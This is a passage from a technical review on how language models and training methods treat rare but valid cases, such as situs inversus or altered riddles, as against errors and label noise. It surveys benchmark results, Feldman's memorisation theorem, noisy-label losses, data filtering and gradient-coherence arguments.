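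Jung and Gonen also tested eight models on real concepts, counting those with at most 15 matches in Dolma as rare and those with at least 500 as common. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with rates for rare concepts and 0.31 with rates for common ones. Models also abstained on invented and rare concepts in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. In the median model, 9% of abstentions on invented concepts would have to change category to match the pattern for rare concepts, compared with 43% for common ones.

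Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. This is reasonable for studying how readily models abstain, but it suggests a problem for rare valid cases. If a model that rejects many invented concepts also tends to reject many rare real ones, its low hallucination rate comes partly from rejecting unfamiliar concepts whether or not they are real. The three models that did best on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on existing concepts.

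Despite the correlation, models may still distinguish rare concepts from invented ones to some extent, because two rates can rise and fall together even if one is always much higher. The rates also don't show whether the models' descriptions of rare concepts were correct. And abstaining includes saying "I'm not familiar with this term", which doesn't deny that the concept exists.

Some models replaced the invented concept with a familiar one with a similar name. Asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation", a model might explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the switch. Suggesting a correction is helpful if the user made a mistake, but "correcting" a rare name that was already right turns a valid question into a different one. A direct test would use real rare names that closely resemble common ones. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues,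 who found that when models were confidently wrong, they often named a more prominent example than the correct answer.

### Images of unusual anatomy

Medical images provide some of the clearest tests of substitution, because the exception is visible and the model does not have to recall it. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models that accept images on 100 pictures of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, including extra fingers, fused kidneys and situs inversus. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has. Three medical students answered the same questions.

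| | Correct on typical images | Correct on rare variants | Gave the typical answer for a rare variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |

Across all 25 models, average accuracy fell from 71% to 28%. When GPT-5 got a rare variant wrong, it gave the typical answer nearly nine times in ten. When patients had a single fused kidney, models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Models that could answer "unsure" did so for only 2.5% of the rare variants, slightly less often than for typical images.

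A warning that the image might show unusual anatomy raised accuracy on rare variants by 4 to 14 percentage points in seven of the eight models tested and lowered it by 6 points in the eighth. More reasoning and larger model size made little difference. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, got 26% of the rare variants right, while the smallest, with two billion, got 25%.

The models may have made these errors because they ignored the anomaly or because they didn't see it clearly enough. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations better in *Your other Left!*. They rotated and flipped abdominal CT scans, then asked about the relative positions of two organs. On left–right questions, 50.6% of GPT-4o's answers were correct for the image, no better than guessing, but 75.7% matched standard anatomy. When Wolf and colleagues labeled the organs with letters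 and asked only about the letters, GPT-4o's accuracy on position questions rose above 85%. The model could therefore compare positions, but naming the organs led it to answer from general knowledge.

Some of those answers may have followed the usual convention in radiology that "right" means the patient's right, which doesn't change when someone flips the picture. However, the prompt told the model to rely on the image. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and the study by Mayer and colleagues had only four images of rare anatomy for its question about the side of the heart, so neither result gives a reliable error rate for situs inversus.

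A further experiment by Mayer and colleagues shows why tests need ordinary cases. They asked three models to make clinical decisions that depended on the anatomy in the picture. This time the models did much better on rare variants than on typical images. Their explanations suggested that they were choosing the more cautious option rather than getting better at seeing the anomaly. That option was correct for unusual anatomy and wrong for normal anatomy, so their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignored the image. If the test had included only rare variants, the models would have appeared to succeed.

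### Patients whose symptoms point elsewhere

Models have a similar problem with text-only cases. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The descriptions in each pair are nearly identical, but the second has different key evidence, which changes the diagnosis. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96% of them valid. The *bias trap rate* is how often a model that diagnosed the first patient correctly gives the second patient the same diagnosis.

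GPT-5's rate was 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 43%. In 100 pairs, GPT-5 would diagnose the first patient correctly about 54 times. In those 54 pairs, it would repeat the diagnosis for the second patient 28 times, get the second patient right 16 times and give some other wrong answer ten times. Because the test also counts how often both answers are right, a model can't do well by always changing its diagnosis.

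Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to strong expectations about which disease is likely. But they chose cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable, so the errors show that models failed to account for the changed evidence, but not necessarily that they favored the more common disease. All 49 diseases were also fairly common. In one test, an added procedure made Qwen3-32B look for evidence for and against each diagnosis and draw on earlier solved cases. This raised the share of pairs with two correct answers from 12% to 24%, so some of the failure depends on how the model uses the information it is given.

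### Rare diseases

Models don't always do worse on rare diseases, as we would expect if they simply favoured common answers. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 360 published teaching cases and 360 cases from a Chinese hospital's private archive. Radiologists scored each diagnosis from 0 to 3. The table shows how three of the models scored when given only the patient's history.

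| Model | Teaching cases: rare / common | Hospital cases: rare / common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.56 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.23 / 0.26 | not reported separately |

Nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, but seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases in the hospital cases. The hospital set had only 31 rare cases, and five models did better on those when they also received images, so the reversal is uncertain. Public teaching cases may have been in the models' training text, and authors tend to publish rare diseases with distinctive features. A disease that few patients have can therefore be well represented in that text.

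*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies. The systems ranked the correct disease first in 43% of cases. Accuracy was 52% on RareBench, a collection of cases in which 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. It was 22% on the Phenopacket Store, where 53% of the diseases are that rare. Rarity can't explain all of this gap, because accuracy was also much lower on a third collection with about the same share of these diseases as RareBench. That third collection had only one case per disease, while parts of RareBench have many.

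The review also includes a result that relates more directly to training, in which a model fine-tuned on rare diseases was right 48% of the time on diseases in its training set and 7% on others. Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias, usually because the test cases could have leaked into the training data. If they did, accuracy on unpublished cases may be lower. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that older programs built to help doctors identify rare diseases were still more accurate than language models.

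### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

Altered puzzles can test for substitution without requiring specialist knowledge. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that the ordinary calendar explains the dates. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning.

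The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

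Models that get these riddles wrong give an exotic answer when the correct one is ordinary. So even when another answer is more common in the world, models favour the one that usually follows similar wording. For most medical questions, that is also the answer that fits most patients.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) supports this explanation. All the models it tested did better on simplified puzzles when the same problem was reworded and given a new setting. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same sharp drop across 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Structured reasoning reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

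Reasoning can also lead a model to dismiss an exception. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a question about multiplying rabbits involves a pair that is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. The reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and used the well-known Fibonacci solution. A model would make a similar mistake in medicine if it read that a patient's organs are mirrored and assumed that the note was wrong.

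### General rules that allow exceptions

A model can state a general rule without denying its exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins can't. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the truth of such sentences, called *generics*, does not depend simply on whether they hold for most members of a group. "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a generic, even though most Canadians are right-handed.

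Models handle some of these sentences well. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), all twelve models rated "Ducks lay eggs" as fully accurate, although male ducks and ducklings don't. But models can also reject a sentence that they rate as accurate. Five of the six smaller models did this with "Knives cut people", possibly because of safety training.

"Ducks lay eggs" is a familiar sentence, so checking whether a model accepts it tests little. "Some people have their liver on the left" would be a better test, because it is true but conflicts with a rule that appears many times in training data. A model could accept that sentence and still give the usual answer about a particular patient, so a good test would include both the general statement and a question about a patient.

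### Base models and their post-trained versions

Few studies compare a base model with its post-trained version on rare facts. PhantomBench tested only post-trained models, so its results can't show whether a failure began in post-training or was already present in the base model. Badhe and colleagues write that RLHF leads models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, while Huang and colleagues found many more confident errors after post-training. Both may happen, in different models or on different questions.

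Khalil and Mourad made one of the few direct comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions, for a competition on recalling facts without looking anything up. They asked four such pairs of models for the areas of 100 places, took 8 to 12 samples per question and accepted answers within 5% of the true figure. The first column below shows results with the same text-completion prompt for both versions. The last column shows the difference on the full competition test, which covered six kinds of fact.

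| Model | Most frequent answer correct, base → post-trained | Correct answer in at least one sample, base → post-trained | Loss on the full test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% → 58% | 95% → 69% | 8.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 32% | 84% → 47% | 8.5 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% → 66% | 90% → 87% | 1.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 64% | 82% → 77% | 0 points |

Many correct answers disappeared from the samples of both Gemma 3 models. The other two models lost little, so the loss depends on how the developers did post-training. The Gemma 3 models lost much less on the full test than on areas.

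A dozen samples can't establish Khalil and Mourad's claim that the tuned Gemma model forgot facts, because an answer with a probability of 5% would be missing from more than half of sets that size. The paper describes the second column in one place as a comparison using the same prompt and in another as base completions against chat replies, so the difference in format may explain part of the drop. It also doesn't break down the results by rarity, and recalling an exact number is different from recalling an exception.

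Khalil and Mourad's work on award winners shows that a rare correct answer is hard to recognise from samples alone. Some awards have hundreds of winners, and a real winner may appear in only three of 64 samples, just as an invented one may. They therefore asked the model separately, eight times, whether each rare candidate had won the award. On validation data, the share of "yes" replies ranked a real winner above a false one about 75% of the time. Adding back the candidates that passed this check raised the score on award questions by 2.7 points.

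## Why the loss on one example cannot separate a rare truth from an error

Suppose a model reads patients' files and predicts which side the liver is on. Two files say "left", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01 each time. One patient has mirrored organs, while the other has ordinary anatomy and a clerk typed the wrong word. The log loss is −log 0.01, or 4.6, for both files. The correction at the model's output is also the same, because the slope of log loss with respect to the logit of "left" is p − 1, or −0.99. Any rule that uses only the loss must therefore treat the two files alike.

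The files may differ in other ways, since the patient with mirrored organs may also have damaged airways or a heart that points right. Weight updates depend on the input as well as the loss, so the network can learn different things from the two files. But if the files differ only in the patient's name, the model has no basis for distinguishing the rare truth from the error.

Discarding high-loss examples can look very successful even when it removes every true report of a rare condition from the training data. With the rates used earlier, a million files would contain about 100 true reports of situs inversus and 1,000 false ones. A filter that removed all 1,100 would be right ten times in 11.

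### Feldman's theorem

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that to be as accurate as possible, a model may have to fit examples that look useless. He treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. The learner knows roughly how subpopulation frequencies are distributed, but not which subpopulations are common. For many subpopulations, it can't work out the right label without seeing an example. Some subpopulations appear exactly once in the dataset.

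A model has *memorised* the label of an example if it gets that label right only because the example was in its training data. Feldman measures this as

Pr(right label, trained with the example) − Pr(right label, trained without it).

If the two probabilities are 95% and 10%, the memorisation score is 0.85. The definition covers only the label, so a model can memorise an example in this sense without being able to reproduce it.

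The theorem gives the cost of not fitting the examples whose subpopulation appears once:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of these examples not fitted),

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over subpopulations. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that were seen once. A model that gets such an example wrong will go on making the same mistake whenever that subpopulation comes up again.

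One of Feldman's examples shows why the learner can't choose which examples to fit. Half of a training set of 10,000 examples comes from 5,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half comes from 50 million subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. About 1,840 of the more common subpopulations will appear exactly once, as will about 5,000 of the extremely rare ones. Fitting the 5,000 examples from the rare subpopulations is almost pointless, because those subpopulations will hardly ever come up again. Fitting the other 1,840 raises accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with getting them all wrong. Since each of the 6,840 subpopulations has appeared only once, the learner can't tell the two kinds apart and has to fit all 6,840 examples to get that gain.

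Feldman also calculated how much error a model adds by ignoring items that appear only once in a sample from a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are items that appear once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that guesses their labels from ten equally common options gets 90% of them wrong, so its extra error is 0.47 × 17% × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so this raises the total error by nearly half.

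The drop in accuracy from ignoring examples seen once depends on having many subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. If those examples all come from far rarer subpopulations, τ₁ is close to zero and ignoring them barely affects accuracy. Situs inversus would appear about once in 10,000 patient files, which is in the range where fitting helps. The theorem concerns average accuracy, so it gives no reason to fit a condition that affects one person in a billion. It also assumes that learning one example improves predictions on the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman calls *coupling*.

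### When a possibly wrong label is worth fitting

Feldman extends the theorem to data with errors. Fitting a label that appears once still lowers expected error if, given the other information available to the learner, that label is more likely to be correct than any other. Not fitting it raises expected error by τ₁ times the margin, which is the recorded label's probability of being correct minus that of the best alternative. If those probabilities are 60% and 25%, the margin is 0.35. If an alternative is more likely, the theorem gives no increase in error for ignoring the recorded label.

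A model should fit a rare label when the input sets the case apart, but not when many similar inputs have a different label. A file that lists the liver's side as "left" but is otherwise ordinary resembles thousands of files labeled "right". By the earlier calculation, such a report has only a 9% chance of being true, so the model should keep predicting "right". If the file also describes a scan that confirmed mirrored organs, ordinary patients are no longer a good guide, and the recorded label is probably the best guess even if the dataset contains no other file like it.

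### Testing the theory on photographs

Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining a model without each example in turn, which would take millions of runs for even a modest dataset. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead used 2,000 models, each trained on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every photograph, it compared the models trained on it with those trained without it.

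About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. These included both unusual photographs and mislabelled ones, yet removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that depended on a single training image. They found 1,298, or 2.6% of the test set, for which exactly one memorised training image raised accuracy by 15 points or more. In most of the pairs they inspected, the two photographs were visibly similar. This is good evidence that memorising one example can help with another, though the models were image classifiers, not language models.

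Training methods that protect privacy provide indirect support, because they limit how much a model can learn from any one example. Feldman cites a study in which such a method reduced accuracy at reading house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise existing work for grouping valid but unusual examples with errors, since methods that stop a model from memorising errors also discard the unusual examples.

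### Discarding examples with a high loss

Networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels. Many methods for noisy data therefore train the network for a while, keep the examples with a low loss and treat the rest as probably mislabelled. This is called *small-loss selection*.

Using high loss to find wrong labels works badly for rare classes. In *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They made the largest class 100 times as big as the smallest and gave half the pictures wrong labels. The network tended to assign pictures from rare classes to common ones, so correct labels in the rare classes had high losses and were hard to tell from errors. In *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) saw a similar overlap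 between the losses of correct and wrong labels when only 20% of the labels were wrong.

Errors can also make up much of the data labeled as a rare class. Suppose one class has 5,000 pictures and another has 50. If 1% of the large class is mislabeled as the small class, half of the pictures with the small class's label are mislabeled. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, point out that earlier methods often assume a similar error rate in every class, which hides this problem.

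### Giving unlikely labels less weight

A gentler approach keeps every example but reduces the influence of labels that the model finds unlikely. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss

L = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. As q approaches 0, this becomes log loss, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The gradient equals that of log loss multiplied by p^q. Another version has a cut-off, below which an example has no effect at all. The table shows how much of the log-loss gradient remains.

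| Probability of the recorded label | q = 0.7 | q = 1 | q = 0.7 with a cut-off at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0 |

At q = 0.7, if the model gives "left" a probability of 0.01, the liver file keeps about 4% of the gradient it would have under log loss, whether "left" is a typing error or the truth. It would take about 25 such files to move the model as much as one would under log loss.

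Always giving the most common label minimizes the loss 1 − p, just as it maximizes the right-or-wrong reward described earlier. If errors are spread evenly over the other labels, the most common label is still the true one, so the errors do no harm.

For q between 0 and 1, the expected loss is lowest when the model's odds between two answers equal their odds in the data raised to the power 1/(1 − q). In the earlier example with 9:1 odds of appendicitis against a kidney stone, q = 0.7 gives 9^(1/0.3), or about 1,500:1. A developer who chose this loss only to guard against bad labels would also teach the model to almost never answer "kidney stone".

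Small gradients also make learning slow. In Zhang and Sabuncu's test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network trained with a loss proportional to 1 − p never got above 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. With log loss, it reached 39.9% after seven passes.

Developers now use the same losses to fine-tune language models. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes the version based on plain probability as recently popular. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared it with log loss and found that the better choice depends on what the model already knows:

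- In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81. Its average score on five benchmarks was 22.7% after training with log loss, 36.5% with plain probability, and 38.2% with a log loss that skipped every token below 0.2.
- In medical reasoning, models started at about 0.50, and the two losses did about equally well.
- On puzzles with words drawn in keyboard characters, which models had hardly seen before, the starting probability was about 0.01 and log loss did better.

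Ignoring unlikely tokens helps when the model is usually right and hurts when those tokens contain what it needs to learn. Both conditions can hold for a rare exception, because a model can know a subject well on average and still be wrong about the exception. A developer who chose the loss for such a subject based on the model's average probability would weaken the training signal from the token "left" in "lower left". The benchmarks did not measure this effect, so its size for rare facts is unknown.

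### Distance from the rest of the class

To separate rare examples from errors, a method needs information besides the loss. Wei and colleagues averaged the network's internal representations of all the pictures with a given label and treated pictures close to this average as correctly labelled. The next table shows how well distance from the average separated correct labels from wrong ones on CIFAR-100. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

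| Wrong labels | Classes with over 100 pictures | 20 to 100 pictures | Under 20 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Distance still works for small classes, though less well. The method assumes that correct examples cluster around one centre and that the calculated centre is accurate. Lu and colleagues point out that the centre is unreliable when wrong labels dominate a class. Their own method calculates the centre only from pictures the network classifies with high confidence and combines distance with a measure based on the network's predictions.

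Even with a perfect centre, using distance from it would protect rare classes better than rare members of a common class. If all the files are labelled "healthy adult", the file of a healthy person with mirrored organs is far from the average, and the method would probably flag it as an error.

### Adding similar examples

More data should help a model learn a rare pattern but not a random error. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues tested this in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021), using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the pictures were atypical and 20% had random labels. They created extra examples by flipping and cropping the pictures.

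Without the extra examples, the network gave atypical and mislabelled pictures similarly low probabilities, and the overlap grew during training. With them, probabilities rose for the atypical pictures but stayed low for the mislabelled ones, until the network began to memorise the errors late in training. The separation lasted longest when D'souza and colleagues altered only the 20% of pictures with the lowest probabilities. Fang and colleagues use a related signal, having found that strong alterations to a picture change the network's predictions more for mislabelled pictures than for correctly labelled ones from rare classes.

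Both methods assume that the label is still correct after the picture is altered. A horizontal flip breaks this assumption for mirrored organs, since it turns a scan of situs inversus into what looks like a scan of ordinary anatomy. In text, paraphrasing adds no independent evidence, because ten paraphrases of a false sentence agree with one another as well as ten paraphrases of a true one.

### How quickly a model forgets an example

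In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split a dataset in half. They trained a network on the first half until it got every example right, then continued training on the second half only. For each example in the first half, they recorded the point after which the network always got it wrong.

| Kind of example | When the network learns it | When the network forgets it |
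| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple and common | Early | Rarely |
| Complex but common | Late | Rarely |
| Rare | Late | Slowly |
| Mislabelled | Often late | Quickly |

When a model trained on one half of a dataset is then trained on the other half, it quickly forgets a mislabelled picture of a horse because the new half contains many correctly labelled horses. It forgets a picture from a rare group more slowly because the new half contains few similar pictures that could overwrite what it learned. Learning time alone doesn't separate rare examples from errors, but learning time combined with forgetting time can.

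On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time identified the errors with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for learning time. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 0.87, while counting how often the network got an example right during the initial training scored 0.90. The main advantage of forgetting time is that its mistakes do less damage. On data without added errors, removing quickly forgotten pictures reduced accuracy less than removing pictures at random, while removing the pictures that the network learned last reduced it more.

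How quickly the network forgets depends on the learning rate in the second round. It forgets nothing if the rate is very low and everything if the rate is very high. Maini and colleagues also prove that a simplified linear model forgets rare examples too if training continues long enough. The proof assumes that rare groups have almost nothing in common with the examples in the new half. An exception that closely resembles ordinary cases would break this assumption. For example, if one word in a long file reveals that a patient's organs are mirrored, training on ordinary files could overwrite the correct answer as quickly as it overwrites an error.

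The wrong labels in these experiments were random, so the results do not apply to a mistake that many examples repeat.

### Filtering text before training

Developers often filter text before training a language model on it, and some likewise take surprise as a sign of error. *SynthCoder* (2025), a system for completing computer code, ranks training examples by perplexity, or surprise, and discards the highest 5% because these are more likely to contain errors. It also discards the lowest 5%, which the model has probably mastered already.

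*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, reports that models predicted the documents removed by two quality filters less well than the ones kept. It takes this as confirmation that the removed text was low quality. That may be right for most of the documents, but valid text on an unfamiliar subject would also be hard to predict.

Other filters use a classifier. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains, developers train it to distinguish a small set of good documents from general web text, then keep the documents it scores highest. Which documents they keep depends on what the good documents look like. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that such filters may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language.

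*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier with a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the documents went from rejected to accepted (the paper's abstract says 7%). The same fact can therefore pass the filter in an encyclopedia article and fail in a forum post. The filter may even favour situs inversus, which doctors describe in formal case reports, over conditions known mainly from patients' own accounts.

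Filters can also remove rare facts just because they remove so much text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the text, and the strictest full set of filters, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%, or about 7% of the English text. If DCLM-Baseline kept English documents at random, a fact that appears in only five of them would be lost about 70% of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.7), while a fact in 100 of them would almost always survive. Real filters don't choose at random, and some of the text they remove is duplicated, so this estimate is rough.

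Mohri and colleagues found that filtering may be unnecessary with enough computation. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models. This may be because a large network can handle bad text separately, whereas in a small network it interferes with everything else.

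This is encouraging for rare text, but Mohri and colleagues measured average prediction loss on three collections of ordinary and educational writing. A model could lose many rare facts without much change in that average. They also estimate that all of Common Crawl would require about 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

They don't expect large models to tolerate every kind of bad data. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it, because the sentence looks just like a true one. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions and had a language model judge them. For questions on medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. That ratio is reassuring for facts in a standard test, but for an obscure fact with one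 or two correct pages, a single wrong page could mislead the model.

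## What training does with consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can have exactly the same loss on a file that records a rare truth as on one that contains a typing error. A hundred files of each kind are easier to tell apart because the true ones resemble one another, while the errors follow no pattern.

### Why agreement speeds up learning

Chatterjee (2020) argues in *Coherent Gradients* that ordinary training picks up this kind of agreement automatically. An example's gradient determines which change to the weights would reduce its loss fastest, and training adds up the gradients of many examples. Suppose m examples each have a gradient of length 1. The sum has length m if the gradients all point the same way, but only √m if they are unrelated, meaning at right angles to one another. A small training step lowers the loss in proportion to the square of this length, which is m² in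 the first case and m in the second.

The million patient files described earlier contained about 100 true reports of situs inversus and 1,000 false ones. If the true reports agreed perfectly and the false ones were unrelated, the squares would be 10,000 and 1,000. The true reports would lower the loss ten times as fast as the false ones, even though there are ten times as many false ones.

In practice, gradients agree only partly. The false reports all name the same wrong side, so their gradients partly agree too, but the gradients from the ordinary files point the other way and largely cancel this shared effect. They also cancel much of the effect of the true reports, except where something in the file, such as a scan result, distinguishes the patient.

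Chatterjee tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits by shuffling between 25% and 100% of the labels. The network learned the pictures with unchanged labels faster than those with changed labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the gradients of correctly labelled examples agree more than those of mislabelled ones. But the network eventually fitted every label, even when all of them were random. Agreement therefore affects how soon a network learns something, but doesn't stop it from memorising noise later.

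### The compression argument

A second argument is about storage. A dataset can be described by writing down some rules, and then writing down the data for someone who already has those rules. The *minimum description length* principle favours the rules that make the total number of bits smallest.

Recording which 1,000 of a million files contain a typing error takes about 11,400 bits, and every further error adds to the list. Listing the 100 true reports the same way would take about 1,470 bits. But suppose the rule "if a scan shows mirrored organs, the liver is on the left" takes 200 bits (an invented figure). It covers all 100 patients and any later ones, and is shorter than a list once there are about a dozen patients.

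Minimising log loss shortens the description of the data, because −log₂ p is the number of bits needed to encode a token to which the model gave probability p. Log loss doesn't count the length of the rules themselves, so any pressure to keep those short has to come from the model's limited capacity and from the way training works. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) found that, as the number of examples grew, small networks needed larger weights to give memorised answers with the same confidence, while the weights needed for a general rule stayed the same size.

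Log loss should therefore favour coherent outliers over noise when a model can't store everything. But the argument applies equally to a false rule that is consistent and very short to describe, such as a hospital template that records every patient's liver as on the right, even for the few patients whose liver is on the left.

### Correct and wrong solutions to the same problems

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from contradictory answers. In the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

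In one version the errors were random, so a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version they were coherent, so every solution to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one is more probable. This exaggerates any preference for the truth if the error can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among five wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 10%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison. If the errors follow a coherent rule, there is only one wrong solution, and the same model gives each solution 50%.

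Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could write:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P(wrong)].

A model that copies the frequencies scores 50% no matter how many wrong solutions there are. The second corpus in the table contains each problem once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus: correct solution wins the pairwise test | Random errors, main corpus: share | Random errors, second corpus: share | Coherent errors, second corpus: share |
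| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

In the main corpus, only the largest model gave the correct solution more than half of the probability, with a lead of nine points. The same model's pairwise result was 37 points above chance. The smaller models were also bad at the mathematics, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions scored 64% instead of 100%. Mistakes of this kind could hide a weak preference for the truth.

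The correct solution gained no advantage over coherent errors at any size. Its share in the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

Even the nine-point lead may not mean that the model gave the correct solution extra probability, because the share excludes errors that aren't on the list. If a model gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to listed errors and 15% to errors that the generator never writes, the share would be 59% (50 out of 85). The model would then have learned the distribution of errors imperfectly, which is a weaker result than a preference for correct solutions.

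Random errors also did less damage when the models wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, the models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of this gap could arise because a correct answer can be the most likely one when the wrong answers split the remaining probability. Majority voting favors the correct answer for the same reason when the wrong answers are scattered.

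### When the correct answer is in the minority

Most of these tests used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, but rare valid cases are outnumbered. One variation paired each correct solution with four wrong ones containing random errors. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share. The models with 86 million parameters gave it 36%, or 31% on problems where the solutions were equally long. This is the closest Krestnikov's work comes to showing that training favours a consistent minority over random errors, but it rests on two training runs.

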